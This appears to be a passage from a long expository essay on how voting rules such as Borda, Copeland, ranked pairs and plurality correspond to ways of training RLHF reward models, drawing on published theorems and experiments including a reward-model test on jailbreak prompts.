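Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when all responses are equally likely to appear, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' rankings. A response that every annotator puts at the 60th percentile therefore beats one that half put first and half put last. Developers have good reason to want this because they train one model for all its users, and an answer that many users find unacceptable is a poor default even if slightly more than half like it best.

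Borda also uses the size of every majority. C's status as Condorcet winner depends on a 10–9 win over B, so C would lose it if one annotator who ranks C just above B swapped them. The same swap would change B's and C's Borda scores by only one vote each.

Borda also satisfies unanimity. An annotator who prefers A to B gives A a vote against every response they rank below B, plus one against B itself. If all annotators prefer A to B, A's total is higher than B's by at least one vote per annotator.

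The most practical argument for Borda is that a developer can estimate Borda scores from anonymous single comparisons. Plurality scores can't be recovered from such data. For example, suppose one panel of two annotators ranks three options BAC and CAB, and another panel ranks them ABC and CBA. Every head-to-head contest ends 1–1 in both panels, but B and C each have one first place in the first panel, while A and C do in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule (a rule that awards fixed points for each position) whose results can be determined from the share of annotators who prefer each option in each pair.

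That argument counts against plurality but not against the Copeland score, which also depends only on pairwise results. But Borda scores are easier to estimate. Comparing a response with a random sample of other responses is enough to estimate its average support, while a full set of Copeland scores requires the majority result for every pair. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs.

### Maskin's defence

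Borda violates Arrow's independence condition, which was long seen as a defect. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin argues that the condition is stricter than it needs to be for its purpose, which is to prevent spoilers. His example of a spoiler comes from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich.

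Under Maskin's replacement condition, the result for two options may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options the voter puts between them. This still prevents Rubio from acting as a spoiler. If his supporters moved him from first place to last, Kasich would win under any sensible rule. No one ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the move, so the result for those two must be the same in both cases.

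The number of options a voter ranks between two others is allowed to matter because it carries information about strength of preference. Maskin proves that an observer who knows a voter's ranking of three options, but has no other way to tell them apart, should expect a larger gap in benefit between two options when the third lies between them. For instance, if the voter's benefits from the three options are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, neighbouring options are on average 2.5 points apart, and the top and bottom are 5 apart.

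This explains the result on the medicine question. Only the two BAC annotators put the direct answer (A) between the balanced answer (B) and the referral (C). If their preference for B over C counts double, C's 10–9 win becomes an 11–10 win for B, the same one-point margin as in their Borda scores of 21 and 20. A defender of Borda would say that these two annotators feel strongly, since they would rather get the direct answer than be referred to a doctor. The inference fails if the observer does know something about the options, for example that the middle one is nearly identical to the one ranked next to it.

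Maskin's main theorem is that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies his weaker independence condition together with five others. The first four require the rule to handle every set of rankings, treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and respond when an option rises in someone's ranking. The fifth is that if separate groups each arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option must stay on top when the groups merge. Nearly all common rules meet the other requirements, so the weaker independence condition sets Borda apart.

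The 11-annotator example illustrates the argument in a special case. Treat the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB as shares of a large population, and suppose first that each has a third. If the rule put A above B, then by symmetry it would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. A and B must therefore tie. In this population, everyone who prefers A to B ranks them next to each other, and everyone who prefers B to A puts C in between, so the result can depend only on how many people prefer A to B. A and B tie when that share is two thirds, A ranks ahead when it is larger, and B ranks ahead when it is smaller.

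The same threshold applies to the other pairs. Among the eleven people, 73 percent prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, so both majorities pass. Only 55 percent prefer C to A, which falls short, so the order is A, B, C. The five people who prefer A to C rank B between them, while the six who prefer C to A rank C directly above A. Under Maskin's conditions, the five therefore outweigh the six.

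Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences not have too large an effect. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for exactly three options that are far from Borda but still satisfy the modified independence condition, so Maskin's proof needs the requirement about merging groups to exclude them. For four or more options and any finite number of voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that modified independence and equal treatment of voters and options leave only Borda, its reverse, and a rule that declares everything tied. Unanimity then excludes the last two.

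Anyone who rejects Borda must explain why the number of responses an annotator ranks between two others should not count when comparing those two, or why something else should count too. A supporter of majority rule can answer that this number depends on which responses the developer happened to include.

### When the annotators are estimating a correct answer

So far we have assumed that people disagree because they want different things. Condorcet also considered questions that have a correct answer, where people disagree because some of them make mistakes. He argued that the option that beats every other by majority vote is most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that this is not strictly true and that Borda sometimes gives a better estimate of which option is best.

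Suppose there is one true ranking, all rankings are equally likely in advance, and each vote is independently correct with probability $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $a(R)$ of the $N$ votes agree with a ranking $R$, then

$$P(R \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; p^{\,a(R)}\,(1-p)^{\,N-a(R)}.$$

For any value of $p$, the most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes. The Kemeny rule, a Condorcet method, selects this ranking.

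Finding the most probable best response is a different problem, because it means adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that put that response first. When votes are very noisy, write $p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. Each ranking's probability is then roughly proportional to

$$1 + 2\varepsilon\,\big(2a(R) - N\big),$$

where $2a(R) - N$ is the number of votes that agree with the ranking minus the number that disagree. Now add this up over every ranking with $y$ on top. Contests between two other responses cancel out, since half of these rankings order them one way and half the other. Only the majority margins of $y$ itself remain, and if every pair has the same number of votes, their sum is largest for the Borda winner.

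For nearly perfect voters, *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports Young's conclusion that the option most likely to be best is instead one whose weakest head-to-head result is at least as good as any other option's. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* says that Young's analysis of very noisy and nearly perfect voters rests on an example that "appears to be flawed", and refers to a later formal treatment by Procaccia and colleagues. The calculation above shows that Borda is right for very noisy votes, at least under the stated assumptions.

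Both cases appear in the 19-annotator example if its 57 comparisons are treated as independent attempts at a correct answer. The ranking C, B, A agrees with 32 of them, more than any other, so the Kemeny rule selects C. But the two rankings that start with B agree with 31 and 30, while the other ranking that starts with C agrees with only 27. If annotators are right 55 percent of the time, B has a 44 percent chance of being the best response and C has a 40 percent chance. C becomes more likely than B when accuracy exceeds about 59 percent. Even the best-fitting ranking agrees with only 56 percent of the comparisons, which suggests that accuracy is below that threshold and B is more likely to be the best response.

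It is less clear how far this carries over to real annotation. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a language model's labels agreed with human labels 63 percent of the time, which they describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators. Two judges with independent errors would agree that often if each were right about 75 percent of the time, which is well above chance. The approximation also requires the total number of votes to be small. Young's argument for Borda is therefore strongest for close calls on which the developer has few votes, and a developer with a large panel for each prompt has less reason to rely on it.

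### Objections to Borda

The usual complaint about Borda is that a Condorcet winner can lose under it, as happens on the medicine question. But a Condorcet winner can never come last under Borda, because it gets more than half the votes in every pairwise comparison and so averages above 50 percent. It loses only when another response has even more support on average.

Borda is harder to defend when it overrules a majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, but red wins because the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. If green is removed, blue wins 3–2, even though nobody ranked green first.

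A defender of Borda can reply that everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. If red wins, three people get an option one place below their favorite, and if blue wins, two people get an option two places below theirs. But that gap is two places rather than one only because green is on the list. If nobody seriously wanted green, the extra place is weak evidence that these two people feel more strongly than the other three.

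The problem grows with the number of responses. With $m$ responses, Borda can pass over one that almost $(m-1)/m$ of annotators rank first. This limit is two thirds with three responses and 90 percent with ten. Borda can fail this badly when the majority all rank the same alternative second, and everyone else ranks that alternative first and the majority's favourite last. Real annotators will seldom split this way, but the example shows that Borda offers little formal protection to a majority when there are many responses.

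Halpern and colleagues report another classic criticism, that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a bold response is worth 10 points to 60 percent of annotators and nothing to the rest. A bland one is worth 3 points to 90 percent of them and 1 point to the others, and a third is worth 2 points to everyone. The bold response beats both others 60–40 and has the highest average benefit, 6 points against 2.8 and 2. But Borda selects the bland response, because it beats the third one 90–10 and so wins an average of 65 percent of its comparisons, compared with 60 percent for the bold one.

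No way of processing comparisons would reliably avoid such errors. Suppose half the annotators prefer one response by 3 points and the other half prefer the alternative by 1. The first response has the higher average benefit. If the margins are swapped, it has the lower average benefit, but the votes still split evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit if annotators' reactions vary around each response's average in the same way, independently across responses, and the variation meets some mild conditions. Bold responses break this assumption because reactions to them vary more. Whether that should count against them depends on the prompt, since blandness makes a poem worse but most developers would probably accept it in medical advice.

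Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. On the medicine question, six annotators rank C, B, A. If two of them pretended to prefer A to B, B would fall from 21 votes to 19 and C would win with 20. An annotator who judges single pairs could do the same by voting for A whenever it appeared beside B. They would first have to guess which responses were close contenders, which is difficult when they see only a few.

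### An experiment on hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns this preference without learning whose it is, and the students who need the grant hear less about it. (With only two options, to mention the grant or not, any majority-based rule would do the same.)

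They first checked the theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value to the annotator was the number itself. Above 0.8, it was either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value keeps rising through 0.8, but the Borda score drops by half at that point, from 0.9 to 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda score.

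Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest of two responses for part of it, and the more harmless one for the rest. Fitting one reward model to all the data combines these two standards without indicating which applies to each comparison. At first the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore picked half the comparisons at random and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite standard.

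They then fine-tuned several reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one, and the "jailbreak rate" is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. A second test measured how often each reward model agreed with human annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

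| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (normal curve) | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (ten levels) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

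The reward model trained on harmlessness alone resists jailbreaks but judges helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both sets of labels judges helpfulness fairly well but prefers the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with the Borda rule, under which a harmful answer can win on average if it is much more helpful than a refusal. The result fits that explanation but doesn't show that Borda in particular is responsible, because almost any way of averaging the two standards would give a rate between 4 and 52 percent.

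Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version fits a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and predicts that response $y$ beats $z$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. Ordinary comparisons are enough to fit either one. A response that one standard strongly favours and the other rejects will win about half its contests against weak and strong opponents alike, and a wide range of scores fits that pattern better than any single number.

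The method detected the hidden disagreement. In the normal-curve version, differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77 percent with harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent with the two combined. Hidden context accounted for the rest.

Judged by their average scores, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did, so detecting the disagreement did not by itself make the reward model safer. The improvement came from ranking responses by the bottom 1 percent of their range, which penalises any response that scores badly by one standard. Ranked this way, the ten-level version failed on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The normal-curve version failed on 38 pairs, which is close enough to 47 that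 the difference could be chance. Scoring by the worst case is also a different voting rule from Borda, and it would strengthen the preference for inoffensive answers.

This is an early result from one small model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the reward models, so the jailbreak rates show only which responses the reward models scored higher. The theorem has had more influence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues start from it in their case against standard RLHF, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats it as established that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count. But Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which discards the margins that Borda depends on and produces the Copeland order instead.

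## The case for majority rule: Copeland and ranked pairs

A developer who collects several votes on each pair of responses can train on every vote or only on the majority's choice. If three of five annotators prefer the first response, a developer who uses only the majority's choice records one win for that response. The rest of the training code stays the same, but the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win instead of by their average support. This replaces Borda with a Condorcet method.

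### From majority labels to Copeland scores

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this result and call the method Copeland RLHF. Take a single prompt, and assume that every pair has a majority verdict, that there are no ties, and that the reward model can give each response any score. With a small penalty on large scores, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(y,z):\;P(y \succ z) > 1/2} \log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2 ,$$

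where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $w(y)$ be the Copeland score of $y$, the number of contests it wins. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$w(y) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \lambda\, r(y).$$

Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides makes the sum include $y$ itself. The right side is then the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more wins always has a higher score. The Borda theorem uses the same argument, with average support in place of majority wins.

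The penalty matters more here than it did for Borda. The proof by Xiao and colleagues omits the penalty and sets the derivative to zero, but the derivative can't reach zero when there is a Condorcet winner. A response that beats all $n-1$ rivals would need $n-1$ values of $\sigma$ to add up to $n-1$, but every value of $\sigma$ is below 1. Training can always reduce the loss further by raising that response's score, so the score grows without limit. If the majority labels contain no cycle, every gap between scores grows this way. The scores still follow the Copeland order, but the size of the gaps depends on the penalty, or on when the developer stops training.

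On the medicine question, C (the referral) has two wins, B (the balanced answer) has one and A (the direct answer) has none. The fitted scores then depend on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Score of C | Score of B | Score of A | Predicted share preferring C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0 | −5.25 | 99.5% |

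C now comes first, as majority rule requires. However, only 53 percent of the annotators prefer C to B, so these scores don't reliably measure how many people agree.

In the 11-annotator example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so the scores don't grow, and the loss is lowest when all three are equal. With equal scores, the trained model produces the three responses in the same proportions as the starting model did.

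Copeland scores also satisfy unanimity if each annotator ranks every response. If everyone prefers A to B, A beats every response that B beats, because every annotator who ranks B above a response must also rank A above it. A also beats B, so it has more wins than B.

### When ordinary training already follows the majority

Developers don't always need majority labels to get the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, and ordinary training finds it. They also prove that ordinary training can miss the Condorcet winner when preferences don't fit the model, as with the nineteen annotators.

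Xiao and colleagues give a different condition, which doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Exactly one annotator must judge each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs and their choices may form a cycle. A response's share of the vote in each contest is then 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so Borda and Copeland scores coincide, and ordinary training puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this result beside the Borda theorem. The two are compatible because this result is a special case of the theorem.

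The condition plausibly describes how companies collect data, since a second annotator doubles the cost of a label. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator for that reason. Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why RLHF works so well in practice despite failing the usual tests of voting rules.

That explanation is weak, because the "majority" in each contest is one person. The theorem guarantees that training finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded votes, which may not be the Condorcet winner among the people the developer wanted to represent. If a randomly chosen member of the nineteen judges each pair on the medicine question, the recorded winner is B 30 percent of the time, C 28 percent and A 17 percent, and the votes form a cycle the other 25 percent. B, the Borda winner, therefore wins most often, even though each dataset satisfies the theorem.

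The condition also applies to one prompt at a time, whereas a reward model learns from many. If nineteen users ask nearly the same medical question and a different annotator judges each version, the reward model will give similar responses similar scores across all nineteen. In effect, it is fitted to nineteen votes on each pair, and the fitted order moves back towards Borda. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets, and recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair. Their study is theoretical, so it does not show whether a language model trained this way would be better.

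Their theorem also requires a flexible reward model, because *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that simpler models can contradict the majority even when every pair is equally common.

### How OpenAssistant merged its rankings

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, deliberately chose a Condorcet method. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's dataset, for which more than 13,500 volunteers produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies. Others then ranked competing replies to the same message, and the project required three rankings for each set.

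To merge the rankings, the project used a variant of ranked pairs:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators put one above the other.
2. Take the majority verdicts from strongest to weakest and draw an arrow from each winner to its loser, skipping any arrow that would complete a cycle.
3. Find the reply that no arrow points to and put it at the top of the merged ranking. Remove it together with its arrows, then repeat until no replies remain.

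In the project's illustration, two annotators rank ABC and one ranks BAC. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two prefer A to B. The arrows form no cycle, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. The method gives the same order in the 11-annotator example, where it leaves out only the arrow from C to A.

The project wanted data for a general-purpose assistant, and Kilcher and colleagues thought opinions varied too much to rely on one person's ranking. They needed a single consensus ranking for training and wanted it to preserve the annotators' preferences as faithfully as possible. Ranked pairs suits this because it always produces a complete order, apart from ties, and overrides a majority only when stronger majorities contradict it.

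The project then split each merged ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Labels taken from one ranking can't form a cycle, so the ideal reward model reproduces that ranking exactly, and its scores grow without limit. Kilcher and colleagues mention an optional loss term to prevent this.

The choice of ranked pairs may not have made a difference often. The settings Kilcher and colleagues list allow at most two replies per message, although the settings changed during the project. With two replies, ranked pairs is just a majority vote. Three annotators can produce a cycle among three replies only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB or the reverse of these. Every majority is then 2–1, so there is no weakest one to drop and an arbitrary tie-break decides. Ranked pairs is more useful with larger panels. The paper reports no comparison with another rule,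 so the project shows that the method is practical but not that it yields a better assistant.

Ranked pairs also handles near-duplicate responses better than Copeland. If the 11-annotator example had a fourth response, nearly identical to C, that everyone ranked directly below C, then B and C would have two wins each, while A and the duplicate would have one. Under Copeland, A would drop out of the three-way tie because the developer happened to sample C twice. Ranked pairs would still select A. Tideman's 1987 paper, which Kilcher and colleagues cite for the method, is about this problem. A model's responses to a prompt often resemble one another, so this is a practical reason to prefer ranked pairs when cycles occur.

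### Why a majority should prevail

Almost nobody objects to majority rule when there are only two responses. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets a single switched vote break a tie. Condorcet methods extend majority rule to longer lists by choosing the response that beats every other one head to head, whenever such a response exists. If the developer selects the balanced answer on the medicine question, ten of the nineteen annotators can object that a majority preferred the referral. Only a Condorcet winner avoids every objection of this kind.

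Supporters of Borda reply that B has more support on average, but B leads on average because it beats A, the direct answer, by a larger margin, and nobody is now proposing to use A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find Borda's choice of red in their colour example counterintuitive for a similar reason. Under majority labels, blue is the majority's first choice, gets two wins and ranks first.

This argument is especially strong in AI training, where the list of responses depends partly on chance in sampling. A Condorcet winner still wins if the developer removes any of its rivals, and adding a response can change that only if the new response beats or ties it. Borda doesn't guarantee this, as the medicine question shows.

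A second argument is that majorities filter out individual mistakes. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it 75 percent of the time. The majority of three annotators is right 84 percent of the time, and the majority of five is right 90 percent. If each annotator is right only 55 percent of the time, the majority of three is right 57 percent of the time and the majority of five 59 percent. Annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose, will make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less.

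This is a good argument for collecting several votes, but a weaker one for discarding the counts afterwards. A reward model trained on all the votes also benefits from the extra annotators, and it can learn that a 3–0 result is more reliable than a 2–1 result. Majority labels have the added advantage that a careless vote on the losing side has no effect, whereas in training on all the votes it narrows the gap between the scores.

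On a fixed budget, a developer who buys three votes on each pair can afford only a third as many pairs as with one vote each. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a simulation with 100 items in which comparing every pair once took 4,950 comparisons and recovered the items' true values with a correlation of about 0.96. Three votes on every pair would bring the total to 14,850. A tournament that chose each new pair according to earlier results did better than the single full round with far fewer comparisons. The problem is less serious for short lists, because three annotators who each rank nine responses supply three votes on each of the 36 pairs.

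### Margins and minorities

A majority label does not record the size of the majority. If 51 of 100 annotators prefer a response, the label is the same as if 99 did. Training on all the votes would give the two responses rewards about 0.04 apart in the first case and 4.6 apart in the second. With majority labels and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is 2.13 in both cases, and the reward model predicts that 89 percent of people prefer the winner.

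The difference affects how often the model gives each response after the last stage of training. If the starting model produces the two responses equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, using all the votes from a 51–49 split makes the majority's response about one and a half times as common as the other. Using majority labels makes it more than a billion times as common. A larger $\beta$ would soften this, but it would soften the 99–1 result just as much, because majority labels lead to the same reward gap in both cases. Even Xiao and colleagues are uneasy about shutting out the losing side. They suggest that when three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a fairer model would produce them 60 and 40 percent of the time.

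How much this matters depends on whether the outvoted annotators were making mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses, using previously unreleased individual votes. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this standard, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

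Three of the researchers then read a sample of 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and labelled the causes. Length was the most common, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting, ambiguous prompts and taste in creative writing were also frequent causes. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The samples are small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels, but it seems clear that most of the minority votes were not mistakes.

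Zhang and colleagues also trained one reward model on majority labels and another on all the votes, both starting from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave the response it scored higher a 79 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 67 percent for the model trained on all the votes. The majority-label model was also more confident on pairs that most annotators called a tie, at 66 percent compared with 58 percent.

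But training on all the votes didn't solve the problem. Both kinds of reward model scored one response above the other by about as much on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Giving each response a single score is therefore part of the problem. The researchers did better with models that predict a range of scores. These were trained on every annotator's vote, so a developer who had kept only the majority labels could not have trained them.

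A pairwise vote can also hide agreement that several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to prompts about value-laden topics drawn from local online discussions. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Selecting one winner discards the other acceptable responses. The researchers give the example of a question about Malaysia's independence, for which 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

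The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each rating had been random and independent, with that same chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded responses on coherent local or practical grounds. The study also counts against any method that aims at a single winner, including Borda, not just majority rule.

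A majoritarian can accept most of these findings. People disagree for good reasons, but the model still has to give one answer at a time, and choosing the minority's answer would disappoint more people. A lower score means only that more people preferred something else, and the response may still be acceptable. If both dates matter, a response that explains both can enter the comparison and may well beat the other two. Many of the disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' data also matter little to the losing side, since a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one.

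Margins measure how many people agree, not how much they care. A 99–1 vote on formatting may matter less to everyone involved than a 51–49 vote on medical advice. A developer who worries about narrow results can still let the majority choose the response and use the vote counts for other purposes, such as deciding which prompts need more annotators. Ranked pairs does use margins, but only to decide which majority to set aside when there is a cycle.

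The reply is most convincing when different people lose on different prompts. More annotators win than lose on any given pair, so the average annotator gets their preferred response more than half the time. The reply is much less convincing when the same group loses repeatedly, for instance on religion or on what a model should refuse to discuss. If 49 percent of a panel lost every vote, the majority labels would be the same as if the developer had never asked them. The majority also depends on whom the developer recruited. Among 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26.

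## The case for counting first choices: plurality and random dictatorship

After reading four responses, an annotator can usually pick the best one faster than they can rank all four. If every annotator sees the same responses to a prompt and marks only a favourite, each is casting a plurality ballot. A reward model fitted to those ballots ranks the responses by their first-choice votes, even though the training code doesn't explicitly implement plurality.

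### From single picks to plurality scores

The usual model for this kind of data extends Bradley–Terry from two responses to any number. It sets the chance that an annotator picks response $y$ from a set $S$ to

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}},$$

a formula called the softmax. Let $w(y)$ be the share of annotators who pick $y$. The loss for one prompt is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \in S} w(y)\,\log \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}},$$

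and its derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is the predicted share of picks minus the actual share $w(y)$. At the minimum the two are equal for every response, which gives

$$r(y) = \ln w(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Responses that annotators pick more often get higher scores, so ranking by reward gives the same order as plurality. If nobody picks a response, training can always reduce the loss by lowering its score further.

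A developer whose code accepts only pairs can turn each pick into several comparisons, with the chosen response beating each unchosen one. Among $n$ annotators, $y$ then beats $z$ in $n\,w(y)$ comparisons and loses in $n\,w(z)$. The scores above predict that $y$ wins with probability

$$\sigma\big(\ln w(y) - \ln w(z)\big) = \frac{w(y)}{w(y)+w(z)},$$

which is exactly how often it wins in the data. This is true of every pair, so no other scores fit better, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives the same result as the softmax.

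On the medicine question, the shares are 7/19 for A (the direct answer) and 6/19 each for B (the balanced answer) and C (the referral). A scores $\ln(7/6)$, or about 0.15, higher than B and C, which tie. Each pick gives two pairwise comparisons, so the 19 picks give 38, of which A wins 14 and B and C win 12 each. The complete rankings contain 57 comparisons. The other 19 are between each annotator's second and third choices, and B wins 9 of them, C wins 8 and A wins 2. Adding these gives totals of 16 for A, 21 for B and 20 for C, which are the Borda scores. With the same loss, the direct answer therefore scores highest on best-only picks and the balanced answer scores highest on complete comparisons.

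The missing comparisons, not the softmax, cause the change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, also covers full rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats ranking as picking the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Fitted to the nineteen full rankings, this model puts B first, with a predicted 40 percent of first choices, followed by C with 37 percent and A with 23 percent.

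The plurality result also requires everyone to choose from the same set. If each annotator instead sees a random set of fixed size from a larger pool, with every set equally likely, the fitted order ranks responses by their average chance of being picked from a set that includes them. Sets of two give Borda, and a set as large as the pool gives plurality. Sets of four fall between the two. An annotator would pick a response at the 90th percentile of their own ranking over three random rivals about 73 percent of the time ($0.9^3$), but would pick a median response only 12.5 percent of the time. In pairs, the figures would be 90 and 50 percent.

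### Who collects best-only picks

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used this format in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. Contractors picked the best of four outputs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these picks with the softmax loss. They needed about 5,000 picks for each style and 60,000 for summaries. Only 5 percent of the queries went to five different contractors, so most prompts received only one vote.

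Meta's Community Alignment, a newer dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to a real election. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made more than 233,000 choices, each time picking one response out of four. On each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four responses. The researchers intend the dataset for work on voting rules, on models that reproduce the spread of opinion, and on personalisation. But a developer could also split the picks into pairs and run DPO on them, which would amount to plurality on the shared prompts.

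*STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, also uses this formula. It applies the softmax to one preferred response and several unranked rejected ones, using DPO's expression for the reward.

### Why first choices might be enough

Picking only the best option takes an annotator little effort. Much of an annotator's time goes into reading the prompt, and Ziegler and colleagues offered four options partly to spread that reading time across them. One pick from four settles three of the six possible pairwise comparisons.

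The other three comparisons may also be less reliable. People may often know which answer they want without a clear view of which is third and which is fourth. Borda gives the order of the bottom two as much weight as the order of the top two, so careless ranking at the bottom can change the winner. But people disagree even about favourites. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four themselves, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with the contractors on only 38 percent of sentiment tasks and 46 percent of summaries from one dataset. The study did not measure how well people agree on third and fourth place.

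Another argument for plurality is that a chatbot normally gives one answer, and plurality selects the answer that the largest number of people would have chosen themselves. If a majority has the same favourite, that response always wins, which isn't guaranteed under Borda. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, the bold response that 60 percent of annotators love would win under plurality, while Borda selects the bland one. Adding a response that nobody ranks first also doesn't change the plurality winner.

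### What a plurality count leaves out

Plurality treats a response that everyone ranks second the same as one that everyone ranks last, since neither gets any first-choice votes. A developer who wants a safe compromise may therefore never find one in the data.

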